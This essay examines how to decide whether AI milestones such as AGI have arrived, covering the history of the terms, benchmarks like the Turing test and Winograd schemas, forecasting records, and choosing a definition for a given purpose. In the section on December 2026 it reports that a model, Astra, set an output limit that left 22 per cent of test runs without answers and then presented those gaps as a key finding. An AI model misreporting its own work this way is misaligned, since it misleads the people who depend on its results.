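# Judging whether an advanced AI milestone has been reached

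## What AI milestones are and why their arrival is hard to recognise

An AI milestone is a named point in the progress of artificial intelligence that people forecast or attach consequences to. Forecasters predict when milestones will arrive, companies write them into contracts, and some safety rules take effect when a system reaches one. Important decisions can therefore depend on whether a milestone has arrived and on what people take it to mean. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US research organisation RAND, describes policy exercises from 2024 in which participants' advice varied dramatically with how they defined the milestone and how much time they thought they had.

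Discussions of AI milestones often use three terms. Human-level AI is AI that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as a person across a wide range of mental tasks, though people dispute the exact meaning. Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI in 2016 by its effect, a change in society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The three terms overlap in everyday use, and Sarma and colleagues treat even AGI as a family of related concepts with no single threshold.

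### A short history of the terms

Replacing a vague question with a test is a habit about as old as the field. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" but dropped it within a paragraph, because settling it by the ordinary meaning of the words would amount to an opinion poll, which Turing thought absurd. Turing replaced it with a test based on a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. The test is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often when a machine takes the man's place. Turing forecast that in about fifty years computers would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions.

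That gave people a number to check, but it also required machines to imitate human limitations. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the player is asked to add 34957 and 70764, pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621, when the correct sum is 105721. To win, a machine has to answer more slowly and less accurately than it could, and Turing wrote that it would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose. He also granted that a machine might think in a way very different from a person's. He called this objection very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if some machine did play the game well. So although passing is some evidence that a machine can think, failing shows little about whether it can.

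The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud (1997), *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about war and arms races. Its definition, which reflects that subject, covers systems that rival or surpass the brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can serve in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence. The systems need not be conscious or work like a brain. Gubrud expected AI to "evolve through varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence", and so doubted that there would be a moment when a machine simply drew level with a person.

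Ben Goertzel, who spread the term, did not know of Gubrud's paper. Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI under the provisional title "Real AI", which seemed too controversial. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he emailed friends to ask for a better title. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel accepted it without much enthusiasm, because no real system will ever be totally general and nobody has a clear idea what "intelligence" means.

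The book's definition also differs from Gubrud's. It says an AGI has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, solves varied problems in varied contexts, and learns to solve problems that it did not know about when it was built. A system could replace people throughout a factory without any self-understanding, or it could learn and control itself while falling well short of a human worker. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, quotes both definitions. Its quotation of Gubrud has only "operations" where his draft has "industrial or military operations", which makes the claim considerably wider.

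The meaning of AGI has drifted further since then. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes how people have come to conflate generality with superhuman ability, although the two are independent. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, thinks AGI arrived with those early language models, as he argued in a 2023 essay with Peter Norvig. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, also knows what today's systems can do, but thinks they still do not qualify because a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the entire internet first.

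### An ability, an effect or an announcement

Someone who claims that a milestone has arrived may be talking about an ability of a system, an effect on the world, or a statement by a company. AGI and human-level AI refer to abilities, while transformative AI refers to an effect. An ability can arrive decades before its effect, because people have to put a technology to use before it changes anything. Sarma and colleagues note that the productivity gains from electricity in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. They also warn against assuming the same lag for AI, since software spreads fast. ChatGPT, for example, had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Still, a researcher who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

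The evidence for abilities, effects and announcements also differs. A developer may have a system with a given ability for some time before anyone outside the company can test it. Effects show up in statistics on work and output, but usually late and mixed with other influences. Announcements are the easiest to date but the weakest evidence. When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was imminent with its model GPT-6 Astra, the date of the statement was certain, but the model's ability was still open to argument.

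The wording of a milestone can change when people expect it to arrive, even if they all mean to talk about the same thing. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for a 50 per cent chance of machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. For the "full automation of labor" it was 2116. A machine better than people at every task could presumably also do their jobs, so the 69-year gap probably doesn't reflect a considered view about technology. Sarma and colleagues list the gap as a framing effect.

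### From idea to verdict

Getting from a vague idea of a milestone to the claim that it has been reached takes several steps. Someone turns the idea into a definition, and the definition into a criterion, which is a written condition that fixes what observation would count as reaching the milestone. A test applies the criterion and yields a score, which a judge uses to reach a verdict. The table compares these steps for a driving licence from an imaginary licensing office and for a judgement about AGI. The AGI example borrows its method from Burnell and colleagues, who would give a system tasks for ten mental faculties, from perception to social cognition, and rank it against a sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Those adults are the comparison group, the people whose performance the system must match.

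| Step | Certifying a driver | Judging AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Someone safe to leave alone in traffic | A machine with the range of a human mind |
| Definition | Can drive on public roads without endangering others | Matches people in all the main mental faculties |
| Criterion | Finishes a 40-minute drive with no dangerous fault and at most ten small ones | Outperforms at least half of the comparison group in each of ten faculties |
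| Test | One route, one car, one examiner, one morning | Private tasks, on the same terms for the system and the adults |
| Score | Six small faults | A percentile for each faculty |
| Verdict | A licence | AGI, or not yet |

Any of these links can fail. The licensing office may define a safe driver as someone who can handle town traffic by day, while the applicant's parents mean someone who can handle an icy road at one in the morning. They use the same term for two ideas, and careful testing can't reconcile them. The term "AGI" likewise has different meanings in Gubrud's work and Goertzel's book.

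Milestone conditions also tend to measure whatever is easy to count. In a driving test, faults are easier to count than good judgement, so the licensing office writes its condition in terms of faults. An applicant who creeps round the route at half speed commits very few, and can meet the condition without showing good judgement. Much AI testing relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and these have the same bias. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train a system specifically to do well on them.

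A test can be flawed even when its criterion is sound. If a driving school drills its pupils on the examiner's route, or an applicant brings a car that brakes by itself, part of the credit for the pass belongs to the school or the car. Similarly, a benchmark's questions and answers can end up in an AI model's training data, which is why Burnell and colleagues want the tasks kept private. The score can also depend on the harness, the software around a model during a test, which controls the model's input, memory and tools. Burnell and colleagues would score model and harness together because people will use them together. This is a bit like concluding that a person has become more intelligent by picking up a calculator, and they admit that the result is odd.

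Scores also vary. Two examiners may mark the same driving test differently. An AI system can vary in its own performance, producing very different results from one attempt at a task to the next, especially when the task has many steps, so a single run is weak evidence.

The comparison with drivers starts to weaken at the step from score to verdict. An examiner who counts six small faults has seen one morning's driving, but granting a licence means predicting how the applicant will drive for the next forty years. With people that prediction is usually right, because someone who has one skill tends to have the related ones. An applicant who can join a motorway will also recognise a stop sign with a sticker on it, so no examiner checks. Nobody can assume this of an AI system. Its profile may be uneven (many writers say jagged), far above human level at some tasks and below it at others, and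 a test that is long enough for people may leave out exactly the tasks at which the system fails. Burnell and colleagues think that even a system in the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions.

### Where AI stood in December 2026

By December 2026 the leading AI systems had nearly reached the maximum score on some of the hardest tests but still needed supervision for a good deal of office work. OpenAI's launch post for *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark named after artificial general intelligence. The model had also helped to solve long-open mathematical problems. Such benchmarks are saturated, meaning that the best systems score too high for the results to distinguish between them. On OSWorld 2.0, a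 test of operating a computer, OpenAI reports a score of 72.6 per cent, with each task taking roughly 40 minutes. Hong and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI tested leading models on work that its own staff do, and the two best, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models being tested. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes abilities that are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Yet when models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows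 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Hong and colleagues stress that the 65 per cent figure does not mean AI is two thirds of the way to doing the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it. The figure may also understate progress. The team dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. An average over the remaining tasks will stay below 100 per cent for as long as testers keep removing the ones that AI can do.

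In November, two writers assessed the next version, Claude Fable 5.2, and reached different conclusions. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defined AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, called the model "almost" AGI. It had turned a tiny USB keyboard into a game console with six games from a single prompt, apparently without any public instructions to follow. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested it and five other models on Epoch's tasks, and none met the standard for an employee.

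Mollick and Epoch largely agree about the facts, but their verdicts differ because they start from different definitions and criteria. Mollick also saw failures of taste and judgement. When asked to recreate a famous literature course, the model first produced a website that was accurate but joyless, and it did not identify the problem until Mollick complained. But Mollick's definition leaves out the physical world, dealings with other people and most actual jobs, whereas Epoch's standard is work that it would accept from its own staff.

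## How intuitive pictures of the milestone mislead

Most people picture human-level AI long before they see a definition of it, and they base that picture on the people they know. Human abilities come in bundles. An accountant who can explain an obscure tax rule can usually also fill in the form, notice that a receipt is missing and phone the client about it. So when a machine does something that only clever people can do, onlookers expect that it can already do the other things those people can do, or soon will.

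The roboticist Rodney Brooks describes this as inferring competence from performance. People hear that a system has performed some task, and they credit it with the general competence they would expect of a person who did the same. Brooks included this error in MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017) and later applied it to language models. In *Roboticist Rodney Brooks on generative AI hype*, he says people assume that anyone so fluent must be able to reason and that white-collar jobs are the ones that need fluent people, so they conclude that a language model must be able to do any white-collar job.

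Experimental evidence suggests that people do generalise like this, and that it misleads them. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of people seeing what a model got right or wrong and then judging where else it might succeed, across 79 kinds of task. These judgements were regular enough for software to predict, but they did not match the pattern of the models' real abilities. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them, presumably because people who saw a model succeed then trusted it on questions it still got wrong.

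### Chess without general intelligence

For decades, chess was the favourite example of an ability that would bring other abilities with it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the ship's computer, HAL, beats an astronaut at chess. *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, an essay on machine chess, observes that this game does more to establish HAL's superior intellect than HAL's control of the ship or its command of English.

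In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program built only for chess would ever be able to beat everyone. He thought a program that could would have general intelligence and a temperament, and might turn down a game, saying "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could not discuss poetry. In any ordinary sense it did not know much about chess either. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Ernest Davis listed questions the program could not answer, such as whether a bishop on a black square will ever stand on a white one, or what checkmate is. It could only produce very good moves. Davis was writing after an earlier match, which Kasparov had won, and thought Hofstadter was still right at a deeper level, because Kasparov had won by stepping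 back from the game and working out where the machine was weak. By the following year, that ability was no longer enough to beat Deep Blue, though it remained useful for nearly everything else.

AI researchers made a general form of Hofstadter's argument when they called a problem "AI-complete", meaning that anyone who solved it would have solved the whole of AI. They modelled the term on "NP-complete", from the mathematics of computation. An efficient method for any NP-complete problem would give an efficient method for every problem in a large class, and mathematicians can prove this by giving a procedure that translates every problem in the class into that one. Researchers who called a problem AI-complete usually had no such procedure, only a feeling that a machine could not, for example, understand a sentence without knowing most of what people know. Brooks still uses the term for the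 endless unusual cases that turn up once an AI system is in use and that seem to need a person's general understanding to fix.

### A test built to need common sense

In 2010, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test designed to require that kind of background knowledge. In one example, the test-taker reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" and must say what "it" refers to. Changing only "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Levesque called such pairs of sentences Winograd schemas, after a 1972 example by Terry Winograd.

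The design blocks the obvious shortcuts. The test uses one sentence from each pair, picked at random, so a rule such as "choose the noun nearest the pronoun" is right exactly half the time. The rules also exclude pairs that a program could solve from words that often occur together, such as "racing car" and "fast" in a sentence about a racing car passing a school bus because "it was going so fast". People scored about 92 per cent on a large sample of the schemas, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

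For several years the test held up well. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best of six systems in a 2016 competition, on a related set of pronoun problems, scored 58 per cent. In May 2019, a language model reached 72.5 per cent on the main set of schemas, and by November another had reached 90.1 per cent. Kocijan, then a graduate student, built the first of these two models, and Davis had written most of the schemas. They and their co-authors concluded that success on the test did not show that a system had common sense, let alone intelligence.

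Kocijan and colleagues give evidence against the test, rather than just changing their minds about it. About 14 per cent of the sentences turned out to be solvable from word associations. When another team tightened the scoring and controlled for leaks from the training data, the models' scores dropped significantly. Models that picked the right noun often could not pick the right explanation for it, whereas a person who knows that the trophy is too large can nearly always say why. Kocijan and colleagues' list of common-sense failures in the AI of their day is out of date, because language models have improved enormously since 2022, but the finding about the test still holds.

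The designers had assumed that a system with the knowledge to solve these sentences would know a great deal more and be able to learn the rest. This is another case of expecting separate abilities to arrive together. Hofstadter, who had been wrong about chess, saw the problem this time, and predicted in a February 2011 email to Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding.

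### What is hard for people and what is hard for machines

People also expect machines to master the tasks humans find easy before the ones humans find hard. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and movement skills of a one-year-old. This is known as Moravec's paradox. He explained it by evolution. Our ancestors were under pressure to see and move well for so long that we now do both without noticing the work. Deliberate reasoning evolved much more recently, and we find it hard because we are bad at it. How hard a task feels is therefore a poor measure of how much computation it needs.

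*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes four fallacies behind overconfident forecasts. One is the belief that tasks that are easy for people are also easy for machines. Another is the belief that progress on a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence, which the engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

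Mitchell takes the name of a further fallacy, "wishful mnemonics", from Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that researchers would call a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" and then believe that it understood. He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. Benchmark names mislead in the same way. A system that outscores people on a "reading comprehension" dataset has only been shown to do better on that dataset, perhaps by using statistical shortcuts, but the headlines are that computers read better than humans. The name ARC-AGI-3 invites the same mistake because it suggests that a high score demonstrates AGI.

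The last of the four is the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain and could do without a body, emotions or a social life. The case against this assumption looks weaker than it did in 2021. Systems with no body now do research mathematics, so at least some of what people call intelligence can exist without these things. Whether the full range of human intelligence can is still an open question, but it matters only for definitions of the milestone that include the full range.

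Moravec's paradox is a good reason to doubt that the tasks people find hardest are also hardest for machines, but it can mislead too, because it doesn't reliably rank tasks by their difficulty for machines. Mitchell lists holding a conversation among the things that people do without effort but that are hardest for machines, and mentions charades as far beyond the AI of the time. Within a few years, language models were best known for conversation.

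### Abilities that came sooner than expected

Bundled reasoning can also make people too pessimistic. Someone who believes a task needs general intelligence won't expect a machine to do it until general intelligence arrives. Hofstadter made this error in his chess forecast, and forecasts about mathematics look similar, although we can't tell from the numbers how each forecaster reasoned.

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, on which the best score at the time was 6.9 per cent. Professional forecasters gave probability distributions through the platform Hypermind, which offered $5,000 in prizes for each question and paid more for accurate forecasts. The forecasters predicted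 a MATH score of 12.7 per cent for June 2022 and a little over 50 per cent for June 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt 2022) reports that the best score at the June 2022 deadline was 50.3 per cent, about what the forecasters had expected three years later.

Carelessness alone doesn't explain the forecasters' error. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, to forecast the MATH score in 2026, and the score reached in 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast. Hypermind's software limited how wide some forecasts could be, but Samotsvety had no such limit. Scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on a video benchmark also beat the forecasts, but resistance to images altered to fool a classifier improved more slowly than predicted.

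One reader of Steinhardt's post suggested that the jump happened because hardly anyone had yet tried to do well on MATH, and because a model that becomes reliable at arithmetic and basic algebra can suddenly solve many problems that depend on them. A low score on a new benchmark may therefore reflect a lack of attempts more than the difficulty of the task. The *AI Performance on MATH Dataset Before 2025* question, which Barnett opened on the forecasting site Metaculus in 2021, resolved at 94.8 per cent.

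A larger exercise found the same pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament brought together 169 people, some experts on particular risks and others "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of prediction. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have an answer so far. Four of those 38 concerned AI tests.

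| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These people were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to be removing far more carbon dioxide from the air than they were. Expertise did not help much overall. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, and individuals in neither group beat a simple formula that continued the current trend.

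Some forecasters improved with practice. Steinhardt published a forecast of MATH scores for June 2023 and explained how they could rise, for example through larger models and better training data. The result, 69.6 per cent, fell near the middle of his distribution (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI Forecasting Two Years In*). But forecasters still make errors. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) scores its author's predictions from January 2026, and the one about the length of software tasks that AI could complete looked too conservative by early March.

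AI sometimes arrives later than predicted. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, checked a collection of public predictions about 2025 and found that most overestimated progress. One said that an AI agent would soon replace half of all white-collar jobs, and another that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within six months. Taylor notes a selection effect, because people who expect a dramatic year are more likely to announce it. Even so, enthusiasts overrated AI's ability to replace workers, whereas forecasters underrated its ability to solve contest problems. A person who treats these abilities as a single milestone can make both errors. One of the predictions that Taylor collected for 2030 avoids this by saying that AI will dominate pure mathematics within five years but have little effect on technology.

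### No fire alarm

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that no event will be striking enough to settle for everyone whether the milestone has been reached. It starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. On Yudkowsky's reading, people hold back because they fear looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it, so people can leave without embarrassment.

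Yudkowsky expected the only signs of approaching AGI to be ones that people could always argue about. One reason is that a breakthrough looks distant even to the people about to make it. In 1901, Wilbur Wright said powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he helped achieve it. Most commentators also judge progress by what they know themselves, although it depends on the people who know most. And experts tend to estimate a problem's difficulty using today's tools, although whoever solves it will have better ones.

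He had also tested some experts in person, at a conference where a panel agreed that AGI was far off. He asked for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two panellists answered. One named a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other was confident that nobody would reach 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas. This second forecast seems to have come true, but only just. About one of the two years remained when the essay appeared, and Kocijan and colleagues date the first score near 90 per cent on a version of the test to June 2019.

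The record since 2017 mostly supports Yudkowsky. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* notes that AI has passed a series of proposed signs, including chess, Go and the Turing test, but none was widely taken to mean that AGI was imminent. It suggests a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad as a possible alarm. AI reached that level in 2025, and people continued to argue about whether AGI was imminent.

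Two parts of the essay have held up less well. Yudkowsky thought people would feel able to say AGI was ten or fifteen years away only once the signs were blatant, shortly before it arrived. By 2025, the heads of several AI companies were naming dates within five years, and few people thought this bold. Saying that AGI was near had become respectable even though people did not agree on the evidence. Yudkowsky also made a bundling error of his own when he mocked scientists who would wait until an AI seemed smart in conversation, on the grounds that such a system would already be an AGI. Language models now converse very well, but people dispute whether they are AGI.

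He claimed that no alarm would sound before there was a running AGI, as if everyone would recognize one once it was running. But Agüera y Arcas and Bach disagree about whether systems that are already running count as AGI. Their dispute points to a bigger difficulty, which is that someone who has to give a verdict can't count on an alarm when AGI arrives either.

### When a solved task stops counting

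Each of these events lost some of its meaning once it had happened. This is called the AI effect, in which people stop counting an ability as intelligence after a machine learns it. Less than a year after Deep Blue's victory, the logician Selmer Bringsjord published "Chess Is Too Easy", an article summarised in Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, it barely made the news, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. The article also reports Hofstadter's view that people redraw the border of "real intelligence" to keep humanity on the right side of it. Hofstadter has redrawn it himself. In Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he grants that Deep Blue plays very good chess but asks, "so what?", since it reveals nothing about how people play.

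Vanity is only part of why people think less of a task once a machine can do it. When a machine does something impressive, either AI is more advanced than people thought or the task needs less intelligence than they thought. Yudkowsky points out a selection effect that favours the second explanation. Nobody knows in advance how much thought each task requires, so the first impressive tasks that machines can do will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. It is therefore reasonable to lower one's opinion of the task a little.

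How much a milestone shows depends on how the machine reached it. Deep Blue used methods that were of little use outside chess, so its win showed mainly that chess can be played that way. Yudkowsky interpreted the success of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best Go players, differently because relatively general learning methods had produced it. By the same reasoning, the MMLU record of 2023 is harder to dismiss than Deep Blue's win. GPT-4 set that record without any training aimed at the test, and a version of GPT-4 with extra training on mathematics set the MATH record in the same year. It is less convincing to say that exams turned out to be easy when one model does well on so many different ones.

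Reclassifying a task is therefore justified when evidence about the system's method, or about what else the system can do, would have persuaded a neutral person. The Winograd designers had such evidence. A machine's success alone does not justify reclassifying a task, and reclassifying it never changes whether a written condition was met. Bringsjord was free to say that chess is too easy to show much about minds. But if he had promised a colleague dinner on the day a computer beat the world champion, he would still have owed it. Refusing would have been moving the goalposts, which means changing what counts as success after the result is known.

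### Listing what one expects

*Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) uses Marvin Minsky's phrase "suitcase words" for terms such as "think" and "intelligence", into which people pack many meanings. Evaluators can address this by listing every trait they expect the milestone to have, however silly it looks on paper, before they look at any results. They can then mark each trait as one their definition requires or one they only expect to accompany the milestone.

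The table does this for Mollick's definition of AGI. The last column gives a standard under which the answer would be different.

| Trait | Under Mollick's definition | Where it would be required |
|---|---|---|
| Matches most experts at most intellectual work on a computer | Required | |
| Proves theorems that no person has proved | Only expected | A definition of superhuman mathematical ability |
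| Does work that an employer would accept from its own staff | Only expected | Epoch AI's standard |
| Runs any part of a factory that now needs human intelligence | Only expected | Gubrud's definition of 1997 |
| Has some understanding of itself | Only expected | Goertzel and Pennachin's book |
| Changes society as much as the industrial revolution did | Only expected | Karnofsky's transformative AI |

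A trait marked "only expected" should not affect the verdict in either direction. A system that cannot run a factory may still meet Mollick's definition, and proving a famous theorem doesn't establish that a system meets it, because "most tasks" refers to the range of tasks a system can do. If an expected trait doesn't appear, that is still worth recording because it is a reason to revise one's picture of AI.

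The result of applying a definition can feel wrong. Many people would hesitate to call a system AGI if no employer would accept its work, even if Mollick's definition allows it. If a trait seems indispensable to them and the definition omits it, the definition doesn't match what they mean, and they should change it before they see the scores.

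## Choosing a definition that fits the purpose of the judgement

When two reasonable definitions give opposite verdicts on the same system, the choice between them depends on what someone will do with the verdict. A forecaster needs to know whether a prediction came true, the parties to a contract need to know who owes what, and a safety team needs to decide when to start taking precautions. Many others only want to be sure they mean roughly the same thing.

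### What the verdict is for

A forecast needs a definition that other people can use to score it later. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its 2026 list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027" and did not define the term. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), notes that Benaich is otherwise careful about scoring. He marks the previous year's predictions each year, and a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them. By that rule, two of last year's ten predictions were right, five were partly right and three were wrong. Nobody can apply the rule to "AGI 2027" because it has no conditions.

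A contract needs a definition that will hold up in a dispute, since each party may gain from a different answer. Under OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, some of Microsoft's rights were to last only until OpenAI reached AGI. jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, a short history of the term, repeats a press report that the contract defined AGI as systems that could make $100 billion in profits. Profit is easier to audit than intelligence, but a system might make large profits without being general, or be general and still lose money.

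The companies later changed the arrangement twice (Aguilera Briones, 2026, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*). At first, OpenAI decided whether it had reached AGI. In October 2025, the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. In April 2026, they rewrote the payment terms so that payments no longer depended on technological milestones. They gave no reason for the change in their public statements.

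Lawmakers can avoid the word "AGI" by setting a threshold for something else, such as the amount of computing power that a developer uses to train a system. Sarma and colleagues call such thresholds attractive but crude. Regulators can observe computing power more easily than a system's ability, but the same amount of computing power does not always produce the same ability, and developers can deliberately stay just under the threshold.

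For everyday discussion, a loose term may be enough. Some critics think AGI is too empty a concept even for that, and jasmi.news treats it as closer to a shared faith than to a technical milestone. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving answers such critics by comparing AGI to a region whose borders matter only when one is close. People setting out from Lisbon for the Alps can agree on the direction, the rough distance and what to pack without knowing exactly where the Alps begin. The exact border starts to matter in the foothills, if one of them has promised to phone home on arrival.

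Irving's comparison to travellers heading for a mountain helps explain how researchers could work towards AGI for two decades without agreeing on what it was. The comparison works less well if researchers mean different things by AGI, because anyone judging whether it has been reached then has to choose between those definitions.

### The cost of being wrong

People usually have to act on a verdict before they are certain of it. They might act when the milestone has not been reached (a false alarm) or fail to act when it has (a missed arrival). How sure they need to be depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

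Suppose a laboratory is wondering whether to tighten its security, and *p* is the probability that a system has reached the milestone. If the laboratory acts, its expected cost from a mistake is (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm). If it waits, the expected cost is *p* × C(missed arrival). Acting is the cheaper choice when the first figure is smaller than the second, which happens when

*p* > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(missed arrival)).

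If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed arrival does 9, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), so the laboratory should start its precautions once the probability that the milestone has been reached passes 10 per cent. At 20 per cent, the expected harm is 0.8 units from acting and 1.8 from waiting. At 5 per cent, it is 0.95 from acting and 0.45 from waiting. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 per cent. That suits someone scoring a forecast, for whom marking a true prediction wrong is about as bad as marking a false one right.

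The estimated harm from missing a milestone's arrival should include only the damage that timely precautions would have prevented, minus the burden those precautions would have imposed.

In practice, the harm from each kind of error is much harder to estimate than the figures of 1 and 9 suggest. Sarma and colleagues describe the harms on both sides but don't quantify them. If dangerous AI arrives and nobody has prepared, the harm will be vivid and people will know what caused it. The harm from excessive caution is real too, but it is slow and spread out. For example, rules may favour large companies that can afford lawyers, and nobody can count the research projects that never began. Sarma and colleagues also warn that this kind of argument can justify almost any precaution. In the formula, raising the harm of a missed arrival from 9 to 999 units lowers the threshold to 0.1 per cent. Anyone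 who uses the rule should therefore publish both estimates so that others can dispute them.

Each action also has its own threshold. A cheap, reversible step does little harm if the alarm is false, so it makes sense even at a low probability, while an expensive step may have to wait until the probability is higher. Sarma and colleagues favour starting with investments that would be useful on almost any timeline, such as expertise in evaluating AI systems.

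A laboratory that thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AGI has arrived can start its precautions and decline to announce AGI without contradicting itself. It does not need to loosen its definition to start them sooner, and doing so would spoil the definition for everyone who uses it to score forecasts. The laboratory may not need a definition of AGI at all to decide when to start precautions, because dangerous abilities could come before AGI on any definition. Sarma and colleagues note that several leading developers' safety rules take effect when a system reaches a specific dangerous ability.

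### What different definitions count

Aguilera Briones sorts definitions of AGI into five families by what each counts as the achievement. The first family counts performance on tasks, and the second counts the replacement of paid work, as in OpenAI's charter. The third places systems on a scale of levels, and its best-known example is *Levels of AGI* (2024) from Google DeepMind. The fourth compares a system's whole psychological profile with a person's, as Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025. The fifth counts efficiency in learning new skills and comes from François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks.

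All of them leave something for the user to fill in.

| What the definition counts | Which people? | Which tasks? | What autonomy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | "Humans", who could be average adults or experts | Whichever ones the person making the claim selects | Not mentioned |
| Replacement of paid work | Workers, but not how skilled or how expensive | "Most" valuable work, with no list of occupations | "Highly autonomous", with no test for it |
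| Levels of ability | A percentile of people, with details still to settle | A wide range, with no fixed set of tests | Graded on a separate scale |
| Psychological profile | Well-educated adults | Ten mental faculties, but not how to adapt human tests to machines | Not stated |
| Efficiency in learning | Ordinary people facing a new kind of puzzle | "A scope of tasks" that the tester chooses | Not stated |

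Task performance is the most popular basis for a definition, and the argument for it is practical. If a system does expert work in most subjects, further requirements can seem like philosophical objections to an obvious fact. But measured performance is only as general as the tasks tested, and the person making the claim often picks them. Mollick's definition, which is based on task performance, sets the standard at matching most human experts, but "most intellectual tasks" does not specify which tasks count.

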